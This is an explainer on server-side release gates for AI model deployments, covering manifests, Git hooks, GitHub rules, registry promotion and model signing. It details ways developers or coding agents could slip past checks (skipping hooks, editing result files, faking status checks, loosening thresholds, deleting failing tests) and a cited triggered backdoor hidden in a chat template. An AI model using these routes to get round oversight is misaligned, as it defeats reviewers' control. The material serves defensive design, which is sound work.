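# Enforcing safety checks on AI model releases with server-side gates

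## What a release gate checks and why it is built into the pipeline

A release gate is a step in a software pipeline that can block a new version of a system from going into production, where customers use it. In ordinary software development, the new version is mostly code, and the gate typically checks whether the tests passed. In machine learning, the new version may be a retrained model, or the same model with a different prompt or one more tool, and an organisation may want a safety evaluation and a reviewer's approval before anyone outside can use it. Release gates are one of the tools of machine-learning operations (MLOps), the practice of building, deploying and monitoring models through automated pipelines.

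### From checkpoint to production

Training produces a checkpoint, which is one or more files that hold the model's weights (the numbers it learned). The checkpoint passes through several systems before it becomes a running service.

Most teams use Git for version control, which keeps the history of a project's files, such as training scripts, prompts, tool definitions and settings. A developer records a change as a commit and proposes it in a pull request, where colleagues can read and approve it before it joins the shared main branch. Git can also run small scripts, called hooks, when someone makes a commit. Checkpoints are usually too large to keep in Git, so the project's files point to a copy stored elsewhere.

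The proposed change starts an automated build and test, usually called continuous integration (CI). A CI server fetches the files, packages the software into a container image (a program bundled with the libraries it needs) and runs the tests. For a language model, the tests include benchmark questions and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), a survey of the software from which AI systems are assembled, places release gating at this stage, on the boundary between training and deployment. Anyone who can edit the gate's configuration file can loosen the gate, because that file, according to the survey, sets the benchmarks to run and the thresholds to enforce.

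A candidate that passes goes into a model registry, a store of model versions that records which ones are approved for production. Examples from the survey include MLflow Model Registry and Hugging Face Hub. Engineers call the step from candidate to approved version "promotion". A deployment system then starts the approved version on production machines, often through Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across many computers. A serving engine such as vLLM loads the weights and answers requests. The release can still change after this. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a routing rule can send live traffic to another model version while every model file stays the same.

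A gate can stand at any of these handovers, from the merge of a pull request to the start of the serving engine.

### What a release contains

An artefact is anything in a release that a team can store and identify. The weights are one artefact, and the others matter because each can change how the system behaves.

| Part | What it does | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Adds a small set of separately trained weights to a base model | Give undefined behaviour on any base other than the one it was trained with |
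| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered units that the model reads | Break the match with the model's vocabulary |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages in the format the model learned | Add instructions that appear nowhere in the system prompt |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the conversation | Alter refusals, tone or quality |
| Tools | Let the model call functions, such as a database lookup | Turn a bad answer into a bad action |
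| Retrieval index | Supplies passages from a document store as extra input | Bring in different, or irrelevant, context |
| Output filter | Blocks or rewrites responses | Let through what it used to stop |
| Serving settings | Fix numerical precision, randomness, length limits and routing | Change outputs from the same weights |

Some of these parts only work in pairs. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning, and a retrieval index depends on the embedding model that built it. If a team updates the model but not the index, search results will get worse without any error message. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no dependency specification describes such pairings and no tool enforces them. They call for an equivalent of the lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every library in a conventional software project.

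*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 120 tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and changed one part of the system at a time. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 0.7 changed 33.3% of outputs. Inserting an instruction through the chat template changed 77.5%. A simple rule-based scorer still accepted at least 90% of the outputs in both cases, so a test suite may report few problems even when the system behaves differently. Across repeats with other models, such edits changed between 15.8% and 100% of outputs, depending on the model and the edit.

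Commercial products show the same sensitivity. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product in March and April 2026 to three changes, none of which altered model weights. First, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Then a caching bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. Finally, a line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, which lowered two models' scores on one evaluation by 3%. These changes reduced quality rather than safety, but a safety regression would reach users the same way.

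*RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a 2025 analysis of retrieval-augmented models, found that adding a single document to the input could significantly alter safety behaviour. Adding more documents made the models more likely to answer harmful questions, even though nearly all the documents were harmless. The cause remains unclear. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier work did not control the content of the retrieved documents, and it varies one factor at a time to separate the effects.

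### A support agent and its manifest

Consider an invented example. A retailer runs a customer-support agent, a language model that can look up orders and search the help pages. A developer adds a tool with which the agent can issue refunds. The release manifest, a file that lists every artefact in the release, might then look like this:

```yaml
release: support-agent
version: 42
model:
  weights:         sha256:9f2c...
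  adapter:         sha256:41b7...
  tokenizer:       sha256:c03e...
  chat_template:   sha256:7ad1...
system_prompt:     sha256:e85b...
tools:
  look_up_order:   sha256:1c90...
  search_help:     sha256:b6f4...
  issue_refund:    sha256:5d2a...   # new in version 42
permissions:       sha256:a17f...   # refund limit, approval rule
retrieval:
  embedding_model: sha256:d94e...
  index:           sha256:08ce...
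output_filter:     sha256:62ab...
serving:
  engine_image:    sha256:f371...
  precision:       int8
  temperature:     0.2
  max_tokens:      800
```

The strings after "sha256" are digests, shortened here. A digest is a value that a standard algorithm computes from a file's bytes. It has the same length for a one-line prompt and for a checkpoint of many gigabytes, and it changes if any byte changes. The manifest is also a file, so it has its own digest, and that one value identifies the whole release. An approver can also attach a digital signature, a value computed with a private key that only the approver holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the manifest and that its bytes have not changed since. The digest and signature establish which release people are talking about, but they don't show that it is safe.

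The good results of last month's safety evaluation do not carry over to version 42, even though the developer has not changed the weights, because the evaluation consisted of chat conversations. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on the same harmful requests with and without tools. It counted a tool call as unsafe if the call broke one of 20 fixed rules, for instance by leaving a required approval field empty or filling it with text such as "skip_approval". A refund issued without a valid approval would be the same sort of violation. In chat, the models refused 44–76% of the requests. When the models had tools, 10–52% of the requests they had refused in chat led to an unsafe call, depending on the model.

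Part of that gap may come from wording, because the prompts in the tool condition also named specific tools, and the models were fairly small. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) also found a milder effect in commercial models that take both images and text. Their average rate of failing to refuse rose from 22.1% to 26.3% with tool use. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), much of the change in refusal behaviour appears as soon as a tool is present, before anyone instructs the model to act. The refund tool could therefore affect conversations in which nobody asks for a refund.

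A manifest can reveal changes only to the items it lists. In experiments by Su and colleagues, comparing digests missed the new temperature and the altered chat template every time because the manifest covered neither. It also flagged a harmless rewording of the system prompt that left every decision unchanged. A changed digest is therefore a reason to run the tests again and see whether the change was for the worse. A manifest for an agent should list many items. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) names prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies as items that release management may need to identify.

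### A written rule and a gate

Suppose the retailer has a policy that staff must test every release for safety. The developer may never have read it, or may think that one extra tool does not count as a release. In either case, the pipeline will deploy version 42 untested unless it has a gate. With a gate, the deployment step checks for a passing test result tied to the digest of this manifest, finds none, and stops.

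Review alone, like a policy, can guide a release decision but does not enforce it as a gate does. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes methods that compare two versions of an agent's permissions and tools so that a reviewer can see what authority the agent has gained. These comparisons help the reviewer decide whether to deploy the new version, but enforcing that decision is a separate step.

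Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) support joining the two in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a systematic review of 44 studies on how principles such as fairness and safety become working controls. They conclude that when compliance checks run separately from deployment, models that fail the requirements, or that nobody has verified sufficiently, may still reach production. In several of the studies, the checks are therefore part of promotion. Butt, Iqbal and Arshad propose machine-readable rules at each stage from data preparation to operation, with promotion only when the required evidence satisfies them. Eraganeni's design sets stricter requirements for riskier models. Under such a scheme, the refund tool would probably move the support agent into a higher tier, because the agent can now spend money.

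This argument is sound as a matter of design, but the measured evidence for it is limited. Many of the 44 studies present architectures or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production. The selection of studies also involved judgement, as the two screeners agreed only weakly on which full texts qualified (a Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One study in the review examined 85 open-source projects that use fairness, privacy or explanation libraries. It found that developers mostly log training metrics and performance, and rarely store the fairness or privacy results that a gate would need to check. Another study, covering 53,925 repositories, found that lightweight experiment tracking was much more widespread than validation after deployment. Similarly, *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports that quality gates for language-model applications are often ad hoc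 and that regressions go unnoticed.

### What a gate must withstand

Most bad releases probably start with an honest mistake. Anthropic's caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the company's own use of the product, and its engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The team tested the system-prompt line internally for several weeks and saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, but a broader set later showed the drop. A gate would have passed both changes, since it can only enforce the checks it is given. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on every change to the product's system prompt, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It did not say in its post whether a failed evaluation will automatically block a prompt change.

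Haste is a different problem, because the person in a hurry knows about the check. If the safety evaluation takes six hours and the refund tool is due this afternoon, that person will be tempted by any option to skip it. Nirujan and colleagues report that teams resist controls that require them to restructure their pipelines, and often treat responsible-AI controls as optional extras. A gate has to be hard for the person with the deadline to switch off, and quick enough that colleagues do not sympathise with an attempt to do so.

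An insider with legitimate access may want a harmful change to go through. Su and colleagues simulated a similar case by adding a malicious instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The altered system made the same decisions as the original on the ordinary test suite, but 81% of its outputs were harmful on 58 prompts containing the trigger. The digest comparison caught the change because the manifest included the system prompt. When the researchers hid the instruction in the chat template, which the manifest did not list, neither the tests nor the digest comparison caught it. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence that an insider has not tampered with the system, and the gate also needs a complete manifest and approval from someone other than the author of the change.

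An outsider with stolen credentials is in the same position. CI systems attract attackers because they hold keys to registries and production clusters. Early in 2026, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, an open-source library for calling language models, to publish a version that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. An attacker who controls a pipeline can add malicious code to its output and still sign it correctly, so a gate that runs inside that pipeline with the same keys offers little protection.

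Coding agents, which use a language model to write code and submit changes, present several of these difficulties at once. An agent often has the permissions of the developer who started it, and it can edit a test as easily as the code being tested. If its task is to get the refund tool through the pipeline, it may be able to do so by deleting a failing check. Developers can give agents standing instructions, and Anthropic's remedies include new guidance in CLAUDE.md, a file its coding agent reads. This is useful, but it is a written rule in the sense above, and a gate should hold even when the agent does not follow the guidance.

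### Failing open and failing closed

A check may also end without a clear pass or fail because the evaluation server is down, the refund test times out, or the result is too uncertain. A gate that lets the release through in these cases fails open, while one that blocks it fails closed. A gate can fail open by accident if its script catches its own error, prints a warning and exits with the code for success, which approves an untested release.

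*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) defines a fail-closed rule as a single logical condition on a signed manifest. A release may go live only if the signature is valid, the manifest has not expired, no blocking finding is open, every readiness requirement (access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval) is met, and the measured risk in each domain, such as fraud or cyberattack, is at or below its limit. Every condition must hold, so a very good fraud score cannot make up for a missing approval, and tightening a limit or adding a finding can never make a blocked release eligible. Any failure leaves the candidate offline, and a material change, such as our extra tool, cancels the earlier approval and requires new tests and signatures. *SAGE* is a proposal, and the signing, review and rollback services it specifies have not been put into operation.

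*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a gate that can quarantine an artefact, as well as allow or block it, and that always leaves a record. The gate verifies signatures "when present", so the policy must determine what happens to an artefact without one. If the policy ignores the absence, an attacker can avoid verification by removing the signature.

A gate that fails closed can block urgent fixes as well as new features. While the evaluation server is down, the retailer cannot add its refund tool or correct last week's version, even if that version is giving out customers' addresses. A fail-closed gate therefore needs an authorised way around it, which makes the gate depend partly on the people who can authorise its use.

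## Checks on the developer's machine and checks on the server

An authorised way to bypass a gate matters little if developers have easier, unauthorised ones. Suppose the retailer's safety evaluation runs as a script on each developer's laptop. A developer who wants the refund tool live this afternoon can edit the script, skip it, or use a laptop that never had it. None of these will work if the script runs on a server that the developer cannot change and that blocks untested releases.

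### Three questions about a check

A client-side check runs on a machine that the person or program making the change controls. A server-side check runs on a system they don't control, and that system also blocks the change if the check fails. Three questions can help when it isn't obvious which kind a check is.

A check is client-side if the developer or coding agent can change the files and settings on the machine that runs it, wherever the hardware is. The word "server" can mislead because a developer may work on a virtual machine in a data centre, and a coding agent may run in a container at a cloud provider.

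Even if a separate platform team owns the CI server, the server often runs checks defined in the same repository as the code it tests, so a developer may be able to change both the agent and the check in one pull request.

Finally, a server-side check is only advisory if the developer can ignore its result. A CI job can run on a well-protected machine, detect that the agent issues refunds without approval, and mark the pull request as failed, but the developer may still be able to merge it.

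A check is server-side if the answer to all three questions is someone other than the author of the change. Whether a check is server-side therefore depends on the author. For example, a check on the CI server is client-side for the engineer who administers that server.

### One push, from laptop to server

Git can run hooks on both the developer's machine and the server during the same operation. When a hook ends, it returns a number called its exit status. Zero means success, and any other number means failure.

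Suppose the developer has added the refund tool to the manifest and wants the change on the main branch of the company's Git server. A branch is a name that points to a commit, and Git calls such names refs. To push is to send new commits to the server and ask it to move a ref to them. Git's reference manual describes five hooks that matter here, in this order:

1. `pre-commit` runs on the laptop when the developer types `git commit`, before the commit exists. It receives no arguments, so the script has to look at the changed files itself. A non-zero exit cancels the commit.
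2. `pre-push` runs on the laptop when the developer types `git push`. It receives the name and address of the server, and one line for each ref with the local and remote names and the commits they point to. A non-zero exit cancels the push before Git sends anything.
3. `pre-receive` runs on the server, once per push, before any ref moves. It receives one line for each ref, with the old commit, the new commit and the ref's name. A non-zero exit rejects the whole push.
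4. `update` runs on the server once for each ref and receives the same three values as arguments. A non-zero exit rejects that ref only, so a push to two branches can succeed on one and fail on the other.
5. `post-receive` runs on the server after the refs have moved and receives a list of those that did. Its exit status has no effect on the push. Teams use it to send notifications or to start a CI run.

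Only `pre-receive` and `update` can serve as server-side gates, and `pre-receive` is usually the better choice. According to Git's page on receiving pushes, the server holds incoming commits in a temporary quarantine directory while `pre-receive` runs. If the hook rejects the push, Git deletes the directory and the commits in it. By the time `update` runs, the commits have moved into the main store. They stay there even if no branch points to them, and a deployment system that accepts any commit ID could still find them.

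The developer cannot switch off `pre-receive` from the laptop. Anything the script prints appears in the developer's terminal, so a good script prints instructions for getting the missing evaluation. GitHub's *Working with pre-receive hooks* shows this output above the line "pre-receive hook declined". The developer can also send short text options with a push, which the server passes to the hook. If the script skips the check when it receives an option such as "skip-evaluation", the developer can bypass the check from the laptop.

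### What local hooks are good for

Git does not copy client-side hooks when someone clones a repository, so a new colleague starts without them. Git's handbook therefore recommends enforcing policy on the server. A developer with the hooks installed can skip `pre-commit` with `git commit --no-verify` and `pre-push` with `git push --no-verify`. They can also disable a hook by removing its file's permission to run, or disable all hooks by setting Git to look for them in an empty directory. A coding agent that runs Git with the developer's permissions can do the same.

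Hooks have recently become easier to install centrally. Until this year, a hook had to be a script in a particular directory. Since version 2.54, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), a team can define hooks in Git's configuration files, including the one that applies to every user of a machine. A company that manages its staff's laptops can therefore give them all a secrets scanner and a manifest check. But a developer can still turn off any of these hooks for one repository by setting its `enabled` value to false. This is useful when a hook that suits most projects breaks one of them, but it means that a centrally installed hook is still a client-side check.

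A company's GitHub administrator asked on Git's mailing list how to impose commit hooks on every developer. In *about git hooks*, brian m. carlson (2020) replied "you don't", because "anything that runs on a developer system cannot be an effective control". The company also cannot reliably find out afterwards who skipped a hook. In the blog post *Mandatory Use of Git Hooks*, carlson adds that developers often have honest reasons to skip one. During a large change, they may save a dozen half-working versions so that they can go back if an idea fails, then tidy up before anyone else sees the result. A compulsory test on every commit interferes with this and teaches people to type `--no-verify` out of habit.

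Local hooks are still worth having as a convenience. Atlassian's *Git hooks* recommends thinking of them this way, and carlson uses them to insert ticket numbers into commit messages. For the support agent, a local hook could confirm in a second that the manifest lists every tool and that each digest matches its file. Without it, the developer would learn of a typing error only after the server rejected the push. A local scan for passwords can also stop a secret before it leaves the laptop. The handbook's worked example uses client-side Git hooks to warn developers that a push is likely to be rejected and server-side hooks to reject it.

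### A rule for the refund agent

The following `pre-receive` hook rejects a push to the main branch unless the manifest in the push has passed its evaluation. It assumes the company runs its own Git server. Whenever a manifest passes, the evaluation server creates an empty file, named after the manifest's SHA-256 digest, in a folder on the Git server. No developer's account can write to that folder.

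```sh
#!/bin/sh
manifest=support-agent/release.yaml
passed=/srv/evaluations/passed

while read -r old new ref
do
    [ "$ref" = "refs/heads/main" ] || continue
    git cat-file -e "$new:$manifest" || exit 1
    digest=$(git cat-file blob "$new:$manifest" | sha256sum | cut -d ' ' -f 1)
    [ -f "$passed/$digest" ] && continue
    echo "No passing evaluation for manifest $digest"
    exit 1
done
exit 0
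```

The first line selects the standard Unix shell to run the script. The next two lines give the manifest's location in the repository and the folder of passes. The `while` line reads Git's input one ref at a time and splits each entry into the old commit, the new commit and the ref's name. `do` and `done` enclose the steps that the script repeats for each ref.

The line with `refs/heads/main` skips every branch except main, because the developer has to push an untested manifest somewhere before the evaluation server can fetch it.

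The line with `cat-file -e` checks that the new commit contains a manifest and rejects the push if it doesn't. It also stops anyone from deleting the main branch, because Git supplies a row of zeros in place of the new commit for a deletion, and the check finds no manifest.

The `digest` line reads the manifest exactly as the new commit stores it and computes its SHA-256 digest. The `cut` command removes the extra text that `sha256sum` prints after the digest.

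The line with `-f` checks for a file with that name in the folder of passes. If the file exists, the script moves on to the next ref. If not, the `echo` line prints a message for the developer, and `exit 1` rejects the push. The script reaches `exit 0`, which accepts the push, only when no ref has failed.

If `sha256sum` were missing from the server, the digest would be empty and the script would test for the folder itself. The push would still fail, because `-f` is true only for an ordinary file. With `-e`, which is also true for a folder, the gate would let the push through unchecked.

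In normal use, the developer pushes version 42 to a branch called `refund-tool`, and the evaluation server tests it and records a pass. The developer then pushes the same manifest to main, and the hook finds the record in a fraction of a second. If someone raises the refund limit between the two pushes, the manifest's digest changes, and the hook finds no record for the new digest.

The rule reads the manifest only in the last commit of a push. Earlier commits in the same push may contain an untested manifest, so the deployment system should not deploy from them. The rule also cannot verify that the files that reach production are the ones in the manifest. Passes do not expire, so if the retailer tightens its safety threshold, it has to empty the folder or start a new one for the new policy. The team should evaluate the current version before switching on the hook, because the hook applies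 to every push to main, including those that do not change the manifest, and would otherwise block them all.

### The same rule on a hosted platform

Many companies keep their code on a platform such as GitHub or GitLab, where they may not be able to install scripts on the server. GitHub offers custom `pre-receive` hooks on Enterprise Server, the edition that a company runs on its own machines, and a site administrator creates and removes them. GitHub's *Creating pre-receive hooks* shows that the administrator selects the script from a repository, so anyone who can write to that repository may be able to change the gate. The administrator must also tick a box to enforce the script's exit status. Otherwise, the hook runs only as a trial.

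According to GitLab's documentation for version 17.6, administrators install a repository's server hooks on the machines that run Gitaly, the part of GitLab that stores repositories. The company can do this only if it manages its own GitLab installation. An older help page, *Server hooks*, lists the feature under the free tier for self-managed installations.

Customers of GitHub's cloud service have to build the gate from ready-made rules instead. An administrator can make the main branch a protected branch, which accepts changes only under certain conditions. One condition is a required status check, a result such as "success" or "pending" that a CI job or an outside service attaches to a commit. Once the administrator marks the refund evaluation as required, GitHub will not merge a pull request until that check succeeds. GitHub's *About protected branches* also describes a rule requiring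 a change to deploy successfully to a chosen environment before it can be merged. The retailer could use this rule to run the agent in a staging area (a copy of production without customers) first. By default, these rules do not apply to the repository's administrators.

Another condition is review. GitHub can require a number of approvals, or approval from the "code owner" of the files that a pull request changes, and it can require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. If a safety reviewer asks for changes and is then unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection, unless the administrator has limited who may do so. The pull request still needs its approvals, but they can come from someone else.

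A ruleset is a newer way to write such conditions. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, but several rulesets can. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that when they overlap, the strictest version of each rule applies, so a project team cannot weaken a company-wide rule by adding a looser one. Anyone with read access to a repository can see its active rulesets, so an auditor can inspect the gate without administrator rights.

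Push rulesets work more like a `pre-receive` hook. They reject any push that changes certain files or contains files of a certain type or size. They cannot run a script, so they could block all edits to the manifest but could not check whether a particular manifest has passed.

The table compares the options by who can change the check and where it is available.

| Control | Who can change the check | Where it is available |
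|---|---|---|
| Required status check on a protected branch | Administrators choose the check; anyone who can edit the CI job decides what it does | GitHub: public repositories on the free plan, private ones on paid plans |
| Push ruleset | Repository administrators | GitHub Team and Enterprise: private and internal repositories |
| Required workflow from another repository | People who can write to that repository | GitHub Enterprise Cloud |
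| Custom `pre-receive` hook | Site administrators and anyone who can write to the script's repository | GitHub Enterprise Server |
| Server hook | Administrators of the server | Self-managed GitLab |

Some rules block a commit less completely than `pre-receive` does. For example, GitHub's enterprise customers can require a ticket number in each commit message. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a commit that breaks such a rule still enters the repository, but the branch is not updated to include it. Anyone with access to the repository who knows the commit's ID can open it. A deployment system should therefore accept only commits that are on the protected branch.

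The rules also differ in how they handle a check that gives no clear result. The merge queue, which merges approved pull requests in order, counts a check as failed if it has not reported within a time limit. The code scanning rule blocks a merge while the scan is running or if nobody has set up the required scanner. Both rules fail closed, but an ordinary status check can fail open because a result of "neutral" or "skipped" also satisfies the requirement.

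### A result file from a laptop

A gate can run on a server and still depend on the developer's machine. Suppose the support agent's evaluation needs a graphics processor that the CI server lacks. The developer runs the evaluation on a workstation and commits the scores in `results.json`. A CI job then reads the file, compares the scores with the threshold and reports success. The platform team controls the job's machine and code, and GitHub enforces the result, but the developer can still change a score in the file from 0.91 to 0.99 with a text editor.

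The three questions have to apply to the step that produces the evidence as well as the step that reads it. The evaluation should run on a machine that the developer does not control, and only that machine should be able to write the results. If a full run for every change is impractical, the server could repeat a random sample of the test prompts and compare the answers. This would catch a careless edit to the scores, but it is weaker than a full run because the results file may be accurate for most prompts and wrong for the few that matter.

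Status checks have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Anyone with write permission to a GitHub repository can set the state of any status check in it, so a developer, or a coding agent with the developer's access token, can send a "success" for the refund evaluation from a laptop without running it. To prevent this, the administrator can name one app as the expected source of the check. GitHub will then block the merge unless the "success" comes from that app.

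This works best if the app belongs to a separate evaluation service. GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI system, also counts as an app, and it runs whatever jobs the repository's workflow files define. If GitHub Actions is the expected source, a developer who can edit those files may be able to add a job that has the right name and always succeeds. Signing the result can add further protection if the developer does not hold the signing key.

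### A change that edits its own test

In another case, the server runs the whole evaluation, but the developer decides what counts as a pass. Say the agent issues 4% of its test refunds without a valid approval. The limit is 2%, set in a settings file next to the agent's code. The developer's pull request adds the tool and also raises the limit to 5%, so the evaluation passes on the CI server.

The same pull request could delete the most difficult test prompts or add a condition that skips the evaluation job. Skipping the job is particularly effective on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a job skipped by its own condition reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the check is required.

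These edits can be honest, because a new tool often needs new tests and an old threshold may be wrong. The trouble is that one person can change both the agent and the standard for judging it in a single step.

According to carlson, code review addresses this problem because a colleague who reads the change will notice that the developer has disabled the tests. He reports that most organisations do this and that it generally works well. However, this is one engineer's experience from 2020, and it concerns ordinary code. A reviewer can easily overlook one changed digit among several hundred lines, especially if a coding agent wrote them and the reviewer is already behind.

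The threshold, the test prompts and the CI job are safer in a separate repository that the agent's developers cannot write to. GitHub supports this with required workflows. An administrator chooses a workflow file from another repository, and GitHub runs it on every pull request to the protected branch. GitHub ignores any branch or folder filters in that file, so a mistaken filter cannot exempt a pull request from the evaluation. Developers can still add their own refund tests in the agent's repository, and the gate can require both sets to pass. To change the threshold, they have to propose it to the people who maintain the shared tests.

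If the tests have to stay in the agent's repository, one way to protect them is a ruleset that requires approval from particular teams when a pull request changes particular files. Any edit to the `evaluations` folder could then need the safety team's approval. However, GitHub lets an administrator set the number of required approvals to zero, in which case the safety team sees the change but cannot block it. GitHub also reads the file patterns in order, so a later pattern can cancel an earlier one.

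The other way is a push ruleset that rejects changes to the files. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example that blocks every push that touches the folder of workflow files, and suggests the same treatment for deployment scripts and settings. This is stricter than review but less convenient. Push rulesets apply to all branches and forks (linked copies of the repository), so nobody can propose a better test without permission to bypass the rule.

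### A pass for an earlier commit

The developer can also change the code after the evaluation passes. For example, the developer opens a pull request in which the agent can refund up to $50, and the evaluation passes. The developer then adds a commit that raises the limit to $5,000. If the platform attached the result to the pull request as a whole, the green tick would remain and the new limit would go live untested.

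GitHub avoids this by attaching each result to one commit. Required checks must pass on the latest commit, and results from earlier commits don't count, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*. Approvals need a separate setting. Unless the administrator chooses to dismiss old approvals when the content changes, a colleague's approval of the $50 limit can also count for the $5,000 limit. A team that builds its own gate should also store each result under an exact identifier, as the `pre-receive` rule above does with the manifest's digest.

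A digest also avoids repeat evaluations. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, the pull request has a new commit but the same manifest, so the CI job can look up the earlier pass for that manifest and report success at once. If results were tied only to commits, the correction would require another full evaluation.

Even a pass on the latest commit may not cover what ends up on the main branch. For example, a second developer might be rewriting the system prompt so that the agent apologises more readily and offers compensation. Each pull request passes on its own, and Git can merge both without a conflict because they change different lines of the manifest. The merged agent readily offers customers compensation and has a tool for providing it, but nobody has evaluated the two changes together.

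GitHub's "strict" setting, the default for required checks, deals with this by requiring the second developer to update the branch from main and rerun the checks before merging. The "loose" setting doesn't require this. A merge queue automates the update and the rerun. It combines each pull request with the latest main branch and the pull requests ahead of it, and merges it only if the required checks pass on the combination.

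The queue can also merge several pull requests as a group, and the administrator can require either every entry to pass or only the final combination. If only the final combination must pass, the main branch may contain an intermediate version that failed or that nobody tested. This does no harm if the company deploys only the final version, but it could cause trouble if someone later rolls back to the intermediate one.

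### An evaluation too slow for a push

A thorough evaluation of the refund agent might take six hours, which is too long to run in a `pre-receive` hook. According to GitHub's *About pre-receive hooks*, all of a repository's hooks on Enterprise Server share a five-second limit, so if the first takes three seconds, the second has two. A push that exceeds the limit fails, and this can happen even if the slow hook is only being tested. GitHub also strongly discourages calling outside services from hooks, so a hook should not contact the evaluation server while the developer waits.

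The remedy is to run the evaluation in advance and have the gate look up the result. On a hosted platform, the evaluation starts when the developer opens a pull request, and the required check stays pending and blocks the merge until the result arrives. On the company's own server, a `post-receive` hook can start the evaluation when the developer pushes to a side branch. The hook should hand over the job and finish immediately, because `git push` does not end until the hook does.

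Slow checks still limit how quickly a team can merge changes. Under the strict setting, every merge makes the other open pull requests out of date. If each then needs a new six-hour run, the team can merge at most four changes a day. A merge queue can allow more merges by testing several combinations at the same time, but its time limit must be longer than the evaluation. Otherwise it will count every run as a failure.

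A team in this position will probably try to run the evaluation only when the agent has changed. There are two common ways to do this on GitHub. If the team sets the whole workflow to run only for certain files, a pull request that touches none of them leaves the required check pending forever, and nobody can merge it. If the team puts a condition on the job instead, GitHub counts a skipped job as a success, so unrelated pull requests can merge. But if the condition leaves out the tools folder, a pull request that changes only a tool can also merge without an evaluation.

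A safer arrangement uses two jobs. A slow job runs the evaluation when it is needed, and a quick job runs every time to look for a passing record for the current manifest. Only the quick job is a required check. If the slow job is skipped by mistake, the quick job will find no passing record and block the merge.

Teams that still find six hours too long to hold up a merge could require a short set of tests before the merge and the full evaluation before release to production. The second gate has to be in the model registry, the deployment system, or the serving platform's admission control, which checks each workload before it starts. A team that retrains its models will probably need this gate anyway, because new weights can reach the registry without a Git push.

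## Blocking a model at promotion, deployment and loading

Suppose the retailer retrains the support agent on last month's conversations. The training job writes 140 GB of new weights to a storage bucket, and the manifest in Git records only their digest. The hook on the main branch does not receive the weights, so it cannot control what the production machines download.

People can also deploy to production without touching the main branch. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* gives the examples of a developer who accidentally deploys a test binary and someone in a hurry who bypasses the tests. Both may have permission to deploy, so an identity check would not stop them. Kubernetes does not stop them by default either. According to *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, an engineering post from the payments company Block, Kubernetes will run whatever image a request points to, even if the company's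 CI did not build it or someone has swapped it since.

To cover these routes, the retailer needs gates in the registry that marks a model as approved, the platform that starts it, and the server that loads its weights.

### Promotion in the registry

Approving a version in a model registry usually means attaching a label to it, such as "production". The deployment system looks up the label and deploys the version it points to, so anyone who can move the label can release a model. To turn promotion into a gate, the registry's administrator takes this permission away from people and gives it to the release pipeline's own account. The permissions might look like this:

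| Account | Upload a candidate | Mark it approved | Start it in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or coding agent | Yes | No | No |
| Training job | Yes | No | No |
| Release pipeline | No | Yes | No |
| Deployment system | No | No | Approved versions only |

With this division, no single account can both bring in new weights and approve them. The pipeline's code needs the same protection as the evaluation's workflow files.

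When a developer asks the pipeline to promote version 42, the pipeline should fetch the files from the registry, compute their digests itself and compare them with the manifest. If it relied on digests in the developer's request, it could approve one set of weights while the registry held another. If it then finds a passing evaluation of that manifest, it moves the label to version 42. From then on, the registry must reject any attempt to overwrite that version. Otherwise a training job could replace the approved files, and the new files would still carry the label.

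Shopify uses a similar step for container images. Every build pipeline calls a central service named Voucher, which checks the new image and signs it according to the checks it passes. Because Voucher does the signing, other teams don't have to manage signing keys.

Google's Binary Authorization product can stop an image from moving to the next stage until it has the required signatures. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, recommend keeping the policy, the list of approved signers and the signatures in separate projects, so that different people can control each. They also suggest requiring several independent signatures, so that an attacker who takes over the vulnerability scanner still lacks signatures from the build system and the testers.

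### Signing a model

A label protects only systems that check the registry. A signature can be distributed with the model, so a cluster or serving engine can verify the approval even if the files came from an untrusted source.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature can cover a whole set of files, such as weights, tokenizer and configuration. A company can sign with its own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system that spares it from storing a long-lived private key. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, set out how Sigstore works. For the retailer's pipeline, the steps would be:

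1. The signing program hashes each file in the model's folder, which means that it computes the file's digest. It writes a list of file paths and digests.
2. The pipeline logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google, and receives a short-lived token.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate. The certificate ties a new public key to the pipeline's identity for a few minutes.
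4. The pipeline signs the list with the matching private key and then discards the key.
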